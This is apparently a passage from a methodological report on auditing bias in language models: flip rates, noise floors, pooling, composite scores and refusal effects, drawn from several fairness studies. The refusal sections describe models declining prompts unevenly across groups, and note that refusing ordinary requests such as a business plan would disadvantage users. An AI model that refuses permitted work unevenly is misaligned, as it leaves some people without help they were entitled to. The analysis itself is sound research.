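Ratios become unstable when an outcome is very rare, and if one group's rate is zero the ratio can be infinite. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions whose context leaves the answer open, the differences between subgroups were near zero for every model, while differential fairness, a ratio-based measure, often had no finite value. On the questions that combined race and gender, it was unbounded for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, but exactly zero (perfect equality) for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models mostly declined to choose an answer, so favourable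 outcomes were too rare for either measure to support a firm conclusion. If developers publish the counts behind each rate, readers can see how rare the outcomes were and calculate whichever comparison they need.

### Merged groups and missing combinations

Suppose a model labels 5% of Italy's scenarios severe, 15% of France's, and 10% each of Canada's and the United States'. If each country has the same number of outputs, Europe and North America both have a rate of 10%. The regional gap is zero, although France's rate is three times Italy's.

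Averages can also hide differences between groups that overlap. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population divided equally between black and white people and, independently, between men and women. A classifier gives a positive result to all black men and all white women, and to nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex get a positive result, so an audit of either race or sex alone finds no difference. But the rate is 100% for black men and 0% for black women. Similarly, a system could favour Italian men and Canadian women while its averages were equal across the two countries and the two sexes.

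Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which several common methods for reducing bias often met the limits for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

An auditor cannot reliably predict the refusal rate for a combined group from the rates for its parts. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for harmful text about different groups and measured how often the models refused. When they combined a frequently refused nationality or religion with "men" or "women", the refusal rate usually fell between the two separate rates, but "Mexican women" was an exception. GPT-4o refused more often for some combinations with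 transgender identities than for the transgender group alone.

Weighting subgroup gaps by group size can also hide large gaps in small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. In their example, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population and differs from the overall rate by 50 points, so it scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. They weight by size because rates for tiny groups are hard to estimate. However, a country that supplies 2% of the outputs and has a rate 50 points above the overall rate scores only 0.01, the same as a country that supplies half of the outputs and has a rate 2 points above it. Publishing each group's size and unweighted gap separately lets readers distinguish these cases.

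### Composite scores

Some audits run many checks and combine the results into one grade. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey et al., 2026) demonstrated this approach on software that ranks job applicants. Language models wrote 100 neutral CVs for each of five jobs, then nine altered versions of each CV. The alterations changed signals such as sex, age, place of residence, languages and disability, and were meant to leave the qualifications unchanged. A separate model ranked the CVs by how closely they matched the job description.

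Nine measures for ten versions of the CVs (the neutral one and the nine altered ones) made 90 checks. The audit classed 86 as "pass", four as "investigate" and none as "fail". The overall risk score was

(3 × fails + 1 × investigates) / (3 × checks) = 4/270 ≈ 1.5%,

and any score below 15% counts as low risk.

The formula can produce a low-risk score despite serious failures. If one altered version had failed all nine of its checks and everything else had passed, the score would have been 27/270, or 10%, which is still low risk. The system would have needed 14 outright failures to reach medium risk. Some of the passes were also automatic. Seven of the nine measures compare a version with the neutral CVs, so the neutral version is compared with itself and cannot fail them.

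All the rate-based measures gave passing results, including the share of the original top ten who stayed in the top ten, the ratio based on the four-fifths rule, and the gaps in how often qualified applicants made the shortlist. These measures do not detect movement within the shortlist, such as a fall from first place to ninth. All four "investigate" results came from measures that use rank order.

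One of the four results concerned the version that presented applicants as older women with a disability. Their ranks changed by an average of 5.3 places out of 100, just above the limit of 5. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because the measure ignores direction and these applicants' average match score rose slightly. Some of the change may also have come from rewriting the CVs, since ranks for the other versions changed by 4.3 places or more. The other three results concerned how near the top the qualified applicants appeared. One was for the neutral CVs, so it is a sign of mediocre ranking rather than bias. The other two were for altered versions, one of which did better than the neutral one. All the results come from a single run on synthetic CVs rather than from a system in use.

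The clearest example of dilution in this audit is a passing result. For the same version, 16 of the 500 applicants (3.2%) moved into or out of the top ten, below the 5% limit. Eight left the shortlists and eight joined them. The five shortlists had only 50 places, so 16% of the people on them lost their place. The 3.2% rate looks small because most applicants were never near the top-ten cutoff.

Pooling can also hide differences between groups. In one test by Hasan and colleagues, a change of wording moved accuracy by 12.8 points on questions whose correct answer was no and by 0.3 points on those whose correct answer was yes. The pooled effect was 6.6 points. A composite score is therefore much more informative when reported with each group's worst result and a list of every check that did not pass.

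### Filters and refusals

A filter can also make two countries' rates look equal by removing outputs before the auditor counts them. Suppose a model produces 120 scenarios each for countries A and B, and 12 of A's and 30 of B's are high-risk, so the true rates are 10% and 25%. If a filter then drops 20 of B's high-risk scenarios as implausible, B has 10 high-risk scenarios out of 100, and both countries have a rate of 10%.

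Soleimani's filter for extreme values could hide differences. It may be right to remove impossible scenarios, but the scenarios the filter removes are unlikely to be typical.

An auditor who knows how many outputs are missing can calculate how much they could change the rate. B's rate over all 120 scenarios would be 8.3% if none of the 20 missing ones were high-risk and 25% if all of them were. Without that number, a reader sees only "10%" for both countries.

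Refusals also hide differences between groups when the auditor scores only the answers. Hasan and colleagues asked harmless questions about who might attend a party or a meeting, using names from seven groups (Indian, Russian, Japanese, African, German, French and American). One small model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. On the questions it answered, its accuracy ranged only from 51% to 57% across the seven groups. When refusals counted as wrong answers, the range widened from about 6 percentage points to about 21.

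Even the similar accuracy on answered questions means little, because the model answered "yes" to nearly all of them, whatever the question. Some of the "refusals" may have been replies in the wrong format, since the researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and looked only for a yes or no at the start of its reply. The pattern was also unusual, since for 23 of the 29 models, accuracy with any group of names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters X and Y.

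Larger models refuse unevenly too, though not always to a group's disadvantage. When Khorramrouz and Levy asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for harmful text about 21 nationalities, requests about Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the lowest refusal rates. Requests about Mexicans were among the three most often refused in every model. A refusal here protects the group, so the models protected Mexicans more than Canadians. Refusing to help a Mexican user write a business plan would instead put that user at a disadvantage.

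Putting the refusals back into the sample may not fix the comparison. Suppose a model receives 60 prompts about each of two groups. For the first group, it refuses 20 and gives 10 biased answers to the other 40 (25%). For the second, it refuses 40 and gives 10 biased answers to the other 20 (50%). If the auditor includes the refusals and counts them as unbiased, both rates become 10 out of 60, and the gap disappears.

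In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) observed a milder version of this. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused none. The gap between nationalities may partly reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea rather than prejudice against its people.

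The researchers then scored the outputs with seven automatic measures of bias, first without the refusals and then with them. On a measure that used a dictionary of biased words, North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high as Americans without the refusals and 1.95 times as high with them. When a language model judged the answers, the ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03, and with a second judge it fell from 4.96 to 3.78. A polite refusal contains no biased language, so including refusals made the group that was refused more often look better treated. Scoring individual outputs more accurately would not solve this, because a single refusal doesn't show which group is refused more often.

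One measure appeared to pick up the difference in refusals, but only because its list of offensive words includes "can", which matched the "can" in "I can't". The first version of the filter looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that used a curly one. With that version, the ratio of refusals on the prompts about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

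Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the bias in its completed answers, and counting separately the answers that begin with a disclaimer. For country scenarios, the equivalent is a short table showing how many outputs the developer requested for each country, how many the model refused, how many each filter removed, and how many remained.

### How finely to divide the data

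Many of these remedies divide the outputs into smaller groups, and an auditor who keeps dividing will eventually find a group that looks badly treated. If 1,000 subgroups have no true differences and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about 50 tests will give false alarms unless the auditor corrects for the number of comparisons.

Unlimited data would remove the false alarms caused by chance, but it would not answer every objection to dividing people into very small groups. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor can define a group after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group of people it misclassified. A model with 95% accuracy has a 100% error rate for the group made up of the 5% it got wrong. They therefore limit the audit to groups defined by simple rules based on known attributes, such as "women under 30 in Italy".

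An audit that weights each group's gap by the group's size needs less data than the number of groups suggests. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, but the sample needed to estimate all the weighted gaps to a given precision grows roughly with the number of attributes. Estimating the unweighted gap for a small group still takes many outputs from that group.

Searching through the groups can also take too much computing time. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from people's attributes. If women under 30 in Italy get unusual decisions, knowing someone's age, sex and country helps predict their decision. This prediction problem is very hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods often solve it well in practice. An auditor can train a simple model to predict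 the decisions from the attributes, then examine the groups for which it predicts unusual ones.

Unlike people who study historical records, auditors of language models can generate new data. If a broad search suggests that the model exaggerates energy shortages in Italy, the auditor can request a new batch of energy shortage scenarios and test that single comparison, without correcting for the other comparisons in the first search.

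## Paired experiments: changing the group label and counting label flips

A counterfactual flip rate comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in the group label. Both versions contain the same economic data and shock size, so a flip can only be due to the label or to randomness in the model's answers.

### How flips relate to the gap

Suppose an auditor writes n crisis stories and runs each one twice, once about Italy and once about Canada, and every output is either "severe" or "mild". In a of the pairs, both versions are severe. In b pairs only the Italian version is severe, and in c pairs only the Canadian version is. Italy's rate of severe labels is then (a + b)/n and Canada's is (a + c)/n. Subtracting one from the other removes a, which leaves

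flip rate = (b + c)/n

gap = (b − c)/n.

For a given swap of labels, the size of the gap between the two countries' rates cannot exceed the flip rate. If 2% of the pairs flip, the rates across all the pairs differ by at most 2 percentage points. But a small gap does not imply a low flip rate, because the gap is zero whenever equal numbers of pairs flip each way (b = c), even if every pair flips.

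Two audits of 1,000 pairs can have the same flip rate and very different gaps:

| | Audit 1 | Audit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Italian version is severe | 25 | 50 |
| Only the Canadian version is severe | 25 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 5% | 5% |
| Gap | 0 points | 5 points |

If a developer published only the gap, Audit 1 would appear to show perfect equality, even though 50 stories changed category. The flip rate is the same in both audits, so publishing it alone would hide the fact that every flip in Audit 2 goes against Italy. Publishing b and c separately shows both the number of flips and their direction.

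Pairing makes the estimate of this gap more precise, as it does for averages. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or about 0.7 points in both audits. With two separate samples of 1,000 outputs each and rates near 10%, it would be about 1.3 points. Audit 1 would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points because the two groups' averages are close.

Some studies report direction as a ratio, r = b/c. The gap is the flip rate multiplied by (r − 1)/(r + 1). With a ratio of 2, the gap is 1 point if 3% of pairs flip and 10 points if 30% do. A ratio is therefore hard to judge without the flip rate.

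### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the flips go one way more often than chance would explain. It leaves out the pairs that agree. If the group label has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss.

Suppose 10 of 200 pairs flip, 9 against Italy and 1 against Canada. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the 10 flips would be like ten coin tosses, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. One outcome has ten heads and ten have nine, so the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 1, in either direction, is 2 × 11/1,024, or about 0.02. The lean against Italy is significant at the 5% level. An 8 to 2 split would not be significant, because the probability of a split at least that lopsided is about 0.11.

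An audit with five or fewer label flips cannot find a significant direction at the 0.05 level, because even five flips in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.06. A developer who reports "no significant direction" from five flips would have got that result whichever way the labels flipped.

The test can also miss effects that cancel out across story types, so the auditor should look at b and c for each type as well.

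### Reruns and the noise floor

A flip rate includes flips that would have happened even if the group label had stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured these with FairMedAgent, a program in which a language model handles an invented patient in stages. The model judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, reads the results, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes, and writes up the case. The researchers ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing a word, then compared every run with every other run of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions.

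The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave differing answers in 8.7% of the 4,320 comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for when to advise caution, so some of the differences may come from the vague question. A label such as "severe" would have the same problem if the prompt did not define it.

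Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are about the same size but were at opposite ends of that range, so an auditor cannot assume that similar models have similar floors. A handful of cases is also too few to measure the floor. The researchers first estimated the main model's floor at 13.6%, using four cases.

The same project includes a small pilot that shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5 of 24. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had reworded one prompt in the original condition but not in the others. The pilot also had too few cases to detect a bias or rule one out.

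Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero removed all disagreement between identical runs for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they reached over the internet still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed only 39% of the main model's baseline disagreement.

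Both remedies change the system under test. At temperature zero, a model always picks the more likely answer, so changing the group label would flip the category every time if it moved the chance of "severe" from 49% to 51%, but never if it moved that chance from 51% to 99%. If a bank will use the model at a higher temperature, the auditor should test it at that temperature.

### Why a flip rate at the noise floor is weak evidence

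It is tempting to conclude that a model ignores the label if its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. For a given story, let p be the probability that the model calls the Italian version severe, and q the probability for the Canadian version. Two runs of the Italian version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the Canadian version with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which works out as

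expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)².

The difference between the countries affects the flip rate only through its square, so small differences barely change it. If p is 30% and q is 40%, the two floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. A 10-point difference in how often the model calls the countries severe therefore adds one point to the flip rate.

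If the auditor reruns only one version, the flip rate between countries can be lower than that version's noise floor even when the model treats one country more harshly. For example, if p is 60% and q is 70%, the model treats Canada more harshly by 10 points. Two runs of the Italian version disagree 48% of the time, but the expected flip rate between the countries is only 46%.

The signed gap avoids this weakness because it would show the full 10 points on average. McNemar's test also still works, because flips caused by noise are equally likely in either direction when the label has no effect. An auditor who only wants to know whether the label shifts the model's outputs in one direction across many stories can use either method without reruns. To find out which stories the label affects, the auditor has to run both versions of each story several times.

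### Customer-service calls

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* tested models that grade customer-service agents. Each model read a call transcript and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers edited transcripts from a set of 3,000 real calls to change one of 13 features, including the agent's gender, ethnicity and religion, earlier performance scores, and politeness. They also ran the original transcripts repeatedly to see how often the answers changed without any edits.

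| Model | Flip rate | Rerun rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% | 4.08 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% | 1.88 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0% | 10.57 points |

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku have almost the same flip rate, but rerunning the unchanged transcripts would produce most of DeepSeek-R1's flips, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers changed only when the researchers changed the transcript. Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate is half of DeepSeek-R1's, but it exceeds its own rerun rate by more than twice as much as DeepSeek-R1's does.

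If the altered transcripts have about the same noise floor as the originals, an excess of 4.08 points equals the average of (p − q)², which is not itself a gap. It could come from 4% of transcripts in which the change always reverses the answer, from a shift of about 20 points in every transcript (since 0.2² is 0.04), or from something in between.

The contact-centre study describes the excess flips as fairness violations, which is a stronger claim than its flip rates support. The rates show that the answers depend on features that should not matter, but not whether agents of one ethnicity or gender lose out, because a flip rate counts changed answers regardless of which group they favour. The model averages also combine features with very different flip rates. Showing a model earlier coaching notes about the agent changed 16.4% of answers, whereas changing the agent's gender changed 6.8%.

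### Urgency ratings in emergency departments

*EQUITRIAGE* does report the direction of flips. Five models rated the urgency of 9,346 patients from a Boston hospital's records, with each patient presented once as a woman and once as a man. The scale ran from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The directional ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man was. In the table, "urgent" means level 1 or 2.

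| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Gap in share rated urgent | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 2.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 2.1 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.4 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.2 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.7 points | 63.5% |

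The most important result is that DeepSeek-V3.1's flips went against women more than twice as often as against men, although the model would have passed an audit of the gap alone. Its gap of 2.4 points is well within the 5 points that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. The flip rate and the ratio imply that the woman received the less urgent level in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%. Many of these flips may not affect the gap, because it counts only moves across the line between levels 2 and 3. Among patients with chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man.

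Nemotron 3 Super shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its gap between men and women is under one point, but almost half of its pairs flip, slightly more often against men. Its ratings are unreliable for individual patients, but almost equally so for men and women.

The researchers concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender beyond random variation, because every flip rate exceeded the 5% threshold they had set beforehand. That conclusion is secure only for Gemini 3 Flash, the one model they reran on identical inputs. In the rerun, it changed its rating in 2 of 499 cases (0.4%).

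The last column of the table gives a rough noise floor for the other models. Once name, age and sex are removed, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so any remaining flips are probably noise, although *EQUITRIAGE* presents the removal as a way of reducing bias. The remaining flip rate is 0.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, almost exactly the rerun rate, and 11.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, nearly the same as the flip rate with the details included. Removing age may change the floor a little, so the comparison is not exact.

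On this reading, DeepSeek-V3.1 shows a clear sign of bias in the direction of its flips but almost none in its flip rate. The ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when the details were removed, as the formula with the square predicts. The lean against women is about 4.4 points, and a shift of that size spread evenly over all cases would add only 0.2 points to the flip rate.

An overall ratio near 1 can hide opposite gaps in different age groups. GPT-4.1 Nano's overall ratio of 1.11 is not significantly different from 1, but its ratio was 0.80 for patients under 45 and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over. The flips more often went against men in the younger group and women in the older group. Gemini 3 Flash followed a similar pattern, with ratios of 0.91 and 2.13.

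### Pain treatment

In November 2026, Young and Matthews, who also wrote *EQUITRIAGE*, tested a larger set of models on a different task and found much smaller effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and choose a treatment. The researchers changed the patient's race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex, either by stating them or by using a name, and compared the answers for each version with those for a White man who had the same symptoms.

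One part of the audit tested four models on six cases of acute pain. The other tested 24 configurations of 17 models on the same six cases, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off in some configurations. Most of these models also received 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier bias test called Q-Pain.

Wherever the service allowed it, Young and Matthews reduced noise by running both versions of a case with the same seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. This makes the flip rate harder to compare with the noise floor, because reruns must use different seeds to show any variation and so are noisier than the pairs. The researchers therefore also calculated flip rates between versions run with different seeds.

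None of the 1,386 comparisons between identities in the larger part was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the equivalence tests are more informative. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point. That margin is half the change that patients with chronic pain consider meaningful, and Young and Matthews call it generous for a question about bias. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, which is strong evidence that these models rated pain similarly across identities on this task.

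The evidence on opioids is weaker. The part with four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were offered a strong opioid. The prompts that stated race and sex produced 30 pairs for each identity, but these came from six cases, each run with five seeds. If the model changed its decision on one of the six cases in every run, the rate would move by 17 points. The 50 Q-Pain cases provide stronger evidence, though Young and Matthews still say only that they detected no difference in their opioid results, not that none exists.

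The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. On the cases that asked for a dose, the White male patient received the high dose in 6% of responses in one configuration and 93% in another. The models ran on different services and with different prompt formats, so the model alone may not explain that range. Still, an audit that finds little bias in one configuration is a poor guide to another. The study was exploratory and used one prompt for each set of cases, so other wordings might give different results.

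### Comparing free text

Categories are easy to count, but a scenario or a piece of advice is mostly text. A model's outputs will rarely match word for word, even when it receives the same input twice, so counting changed texts would give a flip rate near 100%. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called FiSCo that compares meaning instead and uses the similarity within each group as the noise floor.

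To test whether responses differ for men and women, the auditor sends the same question with several male names and several female names. A language model splits each response into claims and checks whether each claim in one response follows from the other response. The similarity of two responses is the share of all their claims that follow from the other response. If one response has five claims, the other has four, and three claims in each follow from the other, the similarity is (3 + 3)/(5 + 4), or 0.67.

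The auditor then compares the average similarity between groups with the average within them. With ten responses per group, there are 100 pairs between the groups and 90 within them. FiSCo uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error and allows the two sets to vary by different amounts. Suppose the averages are 0.55 between groups and 0.65 within them, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference of −0.10 is 4.6 standard errors from zero, so the label seems to change the text by more than the usual variation.

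The design sensibly uses several names per group. If the model responds oddly to one man's name, the men's responses also become less similar to each other, so the odd response is less likely to look like a difference between men and women.

However, the significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the 190 similarities as independent observations, when they come from only 20 responses, each of which appears in 19 pairs. An auditor could instead shuffle the group labels among the 20 responses many times and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the real one. Like a flip rate, the score can show that the texts differ, but someone still has to read them to find out which group received worse advice, or whether the difference matters.

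### What the label carries with it

Swapping a group label can change several cues at once, so *EQUITRIAGE* also changed the gender word and the first name separately for two models. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender word and pronouns gave a directional ratio of 1.57, and changing only the name to another of the same sex and race gave 1.02. Changing both the gender word and the name gave 2.15. The gender word alone was enough to put women at a disadvantage, and a matching name strengthened the effect.

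The same experiment is hard to interpret for Gemini 3 Flash. Changing only the gender word flipped 19.2% of ratings and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, although changing both had flipped just 11.7%. The researchers suggest that ratings are more stable when the name fits the patient's sex. But they ran the separate swaps through a different internet service from the original cases. That change may have caused many of the flips, and they did not measure how many.

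Richer signals of group identity can introduce still more differences besides the group itself. In the contact-centre study, changing only the agent's name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0% of answers, and adding phrases such as a word of Spanish raised this to 9.7%. The increase could be a reaction to ethnicity or to the unusual wording. An automatic check had already rejected 20% of the transcripts altered for ethnicity or religion because their meaning had changed. FairMedAgent includes controls for this problem that add a sham attribute or a rare word instead of a real group label, so any flips they cause must come from the wording.

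Developers train models to respond carefully when race or sex comes up, so a model might be even-handed when a prompt states the group and less so when it only hints at it. Young and Matthews tested for this by using names alone, with two names per group in the six cases and ten in the Q-Pain cases, and found no hidden bias. That is reassuring for pain ratings, but an audit that uses only stated labels cannot rule out this kind of bias.

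### What the categories and cases hide

Suppose "severe" begins at a VaR multiple of 1.5, and Canada's multiple is 0.2 higher than Italy's on every story. If none of Italy's multiples lies between 1.3 and 1.5, no story changes category. The flip rate and the gap in severe labels are both zero, although the model rates Canada as riskier every time.

The remedy is to also report the average signed change in the score. The contact-centre study reports the average size of the change, without its sign. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' confidence in their answers moved by 4.7 points when only the ethnic name changed and by 10.3 points when the phrases were added. Part of this movement is noise, since scores also move when the input stays the same.

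Flips happen mostly in borderline cases, so the flip rate depends heavily on which cases the auditor picks. In FairMedAgent, the main model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and the entire noise floor came from the other 21. Suppose changing the group label changes the model's answer in half of borderline cases and in no others. The same model would then have a flip rate of 5% on a test set with 10% borderline cases and 20% on one with 40%. *EQUITRIAGE* deliberately included a larger share of the most urgent patients than the hospital saw (16.8% compared with 5.9%), so its flip rates are not forecasts for that hospital.

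*Belief-Sim*, which uses language models to simulate people's beliefs, warns that low flip rates do not guarantee fairness. One reason is that a model can give everyone the same bad answer. When *EQUITRIAGE* told Gemini 3 Flash to reason step by step, the model put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. The gap between women and men shrank to 0.2 points and the directional ratio to 1.00, but the ratings were useless for deciding whom to treat first.

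### Applying the design to countries

The formulas, McNemar's test and the noise floor work the same way for any label. The results above are harder to apply to countries, because they concern sex, race or religion in American hospitals and in customer service. Models may also have weaker safeguards against bias about countries than about race and sex, so a low flip rate for race is weak evidence that the rate for countries will be low.

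The biggest difference between changing a patient's sex and changing a country is that the country is relevant to the answer much more often. Changing the sex makes no sense for some patients, so *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from hospital records of about 425,000 visits and left 22 of its 9,368 sampled cases unpaired. With countries, a sharp rise in gas prices should usually hurt a gas importer more than an exporter, so a model that never changed its answer would be wrong. Before running the test, the auditor should write down which stories ought to get the same category for both countries and which way the others may differ. FairMedAgent keeps a similar list for medicine, recording in advance what differences between patients a doctor could defend. Flips in the stories that should match are then evidence of a problem, and other flips need a closer look.

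The auditor also has to decide whether to change the rest of the prompt along with the country's name. To test the name alone, the Canadian version must keep Italy's growth and inflation figures, so it describes a partly fictional Canada. Changing the figures too makes the test closer to how a bank would use the system, but a flip may then be a proper response to the figures. Soleimani's comparison of the G7 countries changes both the name and the figures, and his test with news headlines changes neither, so they do not isolate the effect of a country's name. An auditor could also hint at the country through people's names, but these would bring ethnicity and religion into the test.

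With seven countries, the contact-centre study's formula would average the flip rate over all 21 pairs, which can hide a problem with one country. Suppose the model puts the Japan version in a different category from the other six versions in 10% of stories, and those six always get the same category. The flip rate is then 10% for the six pairs that include Japan and zero for the other 15, so the average is 2.9%. The largest of the 21 flip rates is more useful, because the gap between the highest and lowest country in the tested stories cannot exceed it. If the developer also publishes the number of flips in each direction for every pair, readers can see that Japan is the exception and whether the model rates it more harshly or more leniently than the others.

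## Experiments that change the audit instead of the group

Researchers can keep the model and the groups the same and change the audit, for example by requesting a different type of text, raising the temperature or asking for a ranking instead of a rating. If the measured gap depends on these choices, a small gap from one set of prompts is weak evidence about other uses of the model.

### One model and four types of text

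Vladimirova and colleagues, who proposed fairness cards, ran such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They compared Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women. In every prompt, they stated the group in words such as "a woman who is Muslim" and gave the person one of four jobs (chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher).

The audit used four prompt families, one for each type of text the model wrote: profiles of job applicants, short stories, bullet-point accounts of workplace incidents, and personnel memos assessing a candidate. With five wordings per family, two temperatures and five seeds, the audit produced 3,200 outputs, or 800 per group.

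A simple program then searched each output for words on fixed lists. One list had 12 words that the researchers associated with stereotypes, including "submissive", "fanatical", "emotional" and "quiet". An output counted as stereotyped if it contained any of the 12.

Across all the outputs together, the groups looked similar. The largest gap was 6.0 percentage points, in how often the text used a title such as "Mr." or "Ms.", and the gap for stereotype words was 5.1 points. The separate families looked very different:

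| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job profiles | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 6.0 points |
| Stories | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 9.5 points |
| Incident reports | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 11.5 points |
| Personnel memos | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 3.5 points |
| All outputs | 8.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 5.1 points |

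The researchers flagged any group with a rate above 5%. An auditor who tested only stories would have flagged all four groups, and one who tested only memos would have flagged none.

The project page and a passage in the paper's appendix give the highest memo rate as 6.5%, but the appendix's detailed table gives 4.0%. The 4.0% figure is almost certainly correct because it agrees with the overall averages. The 6.5% figure is the rate for Christian men in job profiles.

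### How pooling made the differences look small

The 23% and 5.1-point figures differ partly because the first is a rate and the second is a gap between groups. Stories raised the rate of listed words for every group, and subtracting one group's rate from another's removes any increase they share. Every group's overall rate was above 5%, so the researchers' own rule would have flagged every group in the pooled data too, even though the gap looked reassuring.

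Pooling also made the gap smaller. The gap was above 5.1 points in three of the four families, but the order of the groups varied between families, so some differences cancelled out. Christian men's rate was 5 points higher than Muslim men's in job profiles and 9 points lower in incident reports. The order also varied with the person's job. Among nurses, the rate was 15.0% for Christian men and 5.5% for Muslim men, while among chief executives it was 3.0% and 12.0%.

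Chance cannot explain the difference between stories and memos, but it could easily change whether a rate near the 5% threshold is flagged. Each rate for a single family comes from 200 outputs, so even if the outputs are independent, the 95% interval around 4.0% runs from about 2% to 8%. At the lower temperature, 7 of the 100 memos about Muslim men contained a listed word, which would have been enough to flag them.

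The researchers also reran a fixed set of prompts with five seeds, and the highest group's rate varied from 9.4% to 12.5%. Each seed gave only 32 outputs per group, so that range is the difference between three flagged outputs and four.

The word list is a bigger problem, because a story that mentions "a quiet morning" counts as stereotyped, whoever it is about. The stories were also about a quarter longer than the other texts, and fiction describes moods and settings more often. The audit is strong evidence that the measured rate depends on the type of text, but much weaker evidence that Qwen stereotypes people more in stories.

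### A lead that disappeared at a higher temperature

Vladimirova and colleagues also tested a model that the French company Mistral offers to developers online. They told it that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. Some prompts added that one of them liked birdwatching and the other did not like travelling. The researchers varied the wording, the order of the names, the temperature and the seed, and collected 300 answers.

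When Elena was the birdwatcher, the 50 answers at each temperature were:

| Temperature | Elena is the manager | Philippe is the manager | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 14 | 23 |

At the higher temperature, Elena's lead disappeared and Philippe led by only one answer, so the counts support a weaker conclusion than the reversed verdict the researchers describe. Most of the change came from more unclear answers, in which the scoring program found no plain statement of who the manager was.

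The fairest comparison of the two names averages over both versions of the hobby detail. Elena then leads by 6 points at the lower temperature, and Philippe leads by 7 at the higher one. Each figure is based on 100 answers, so neither lead is distinguishable from chance. An auditor who ran only one temperature could still have published the lead at that temperature as a finding.

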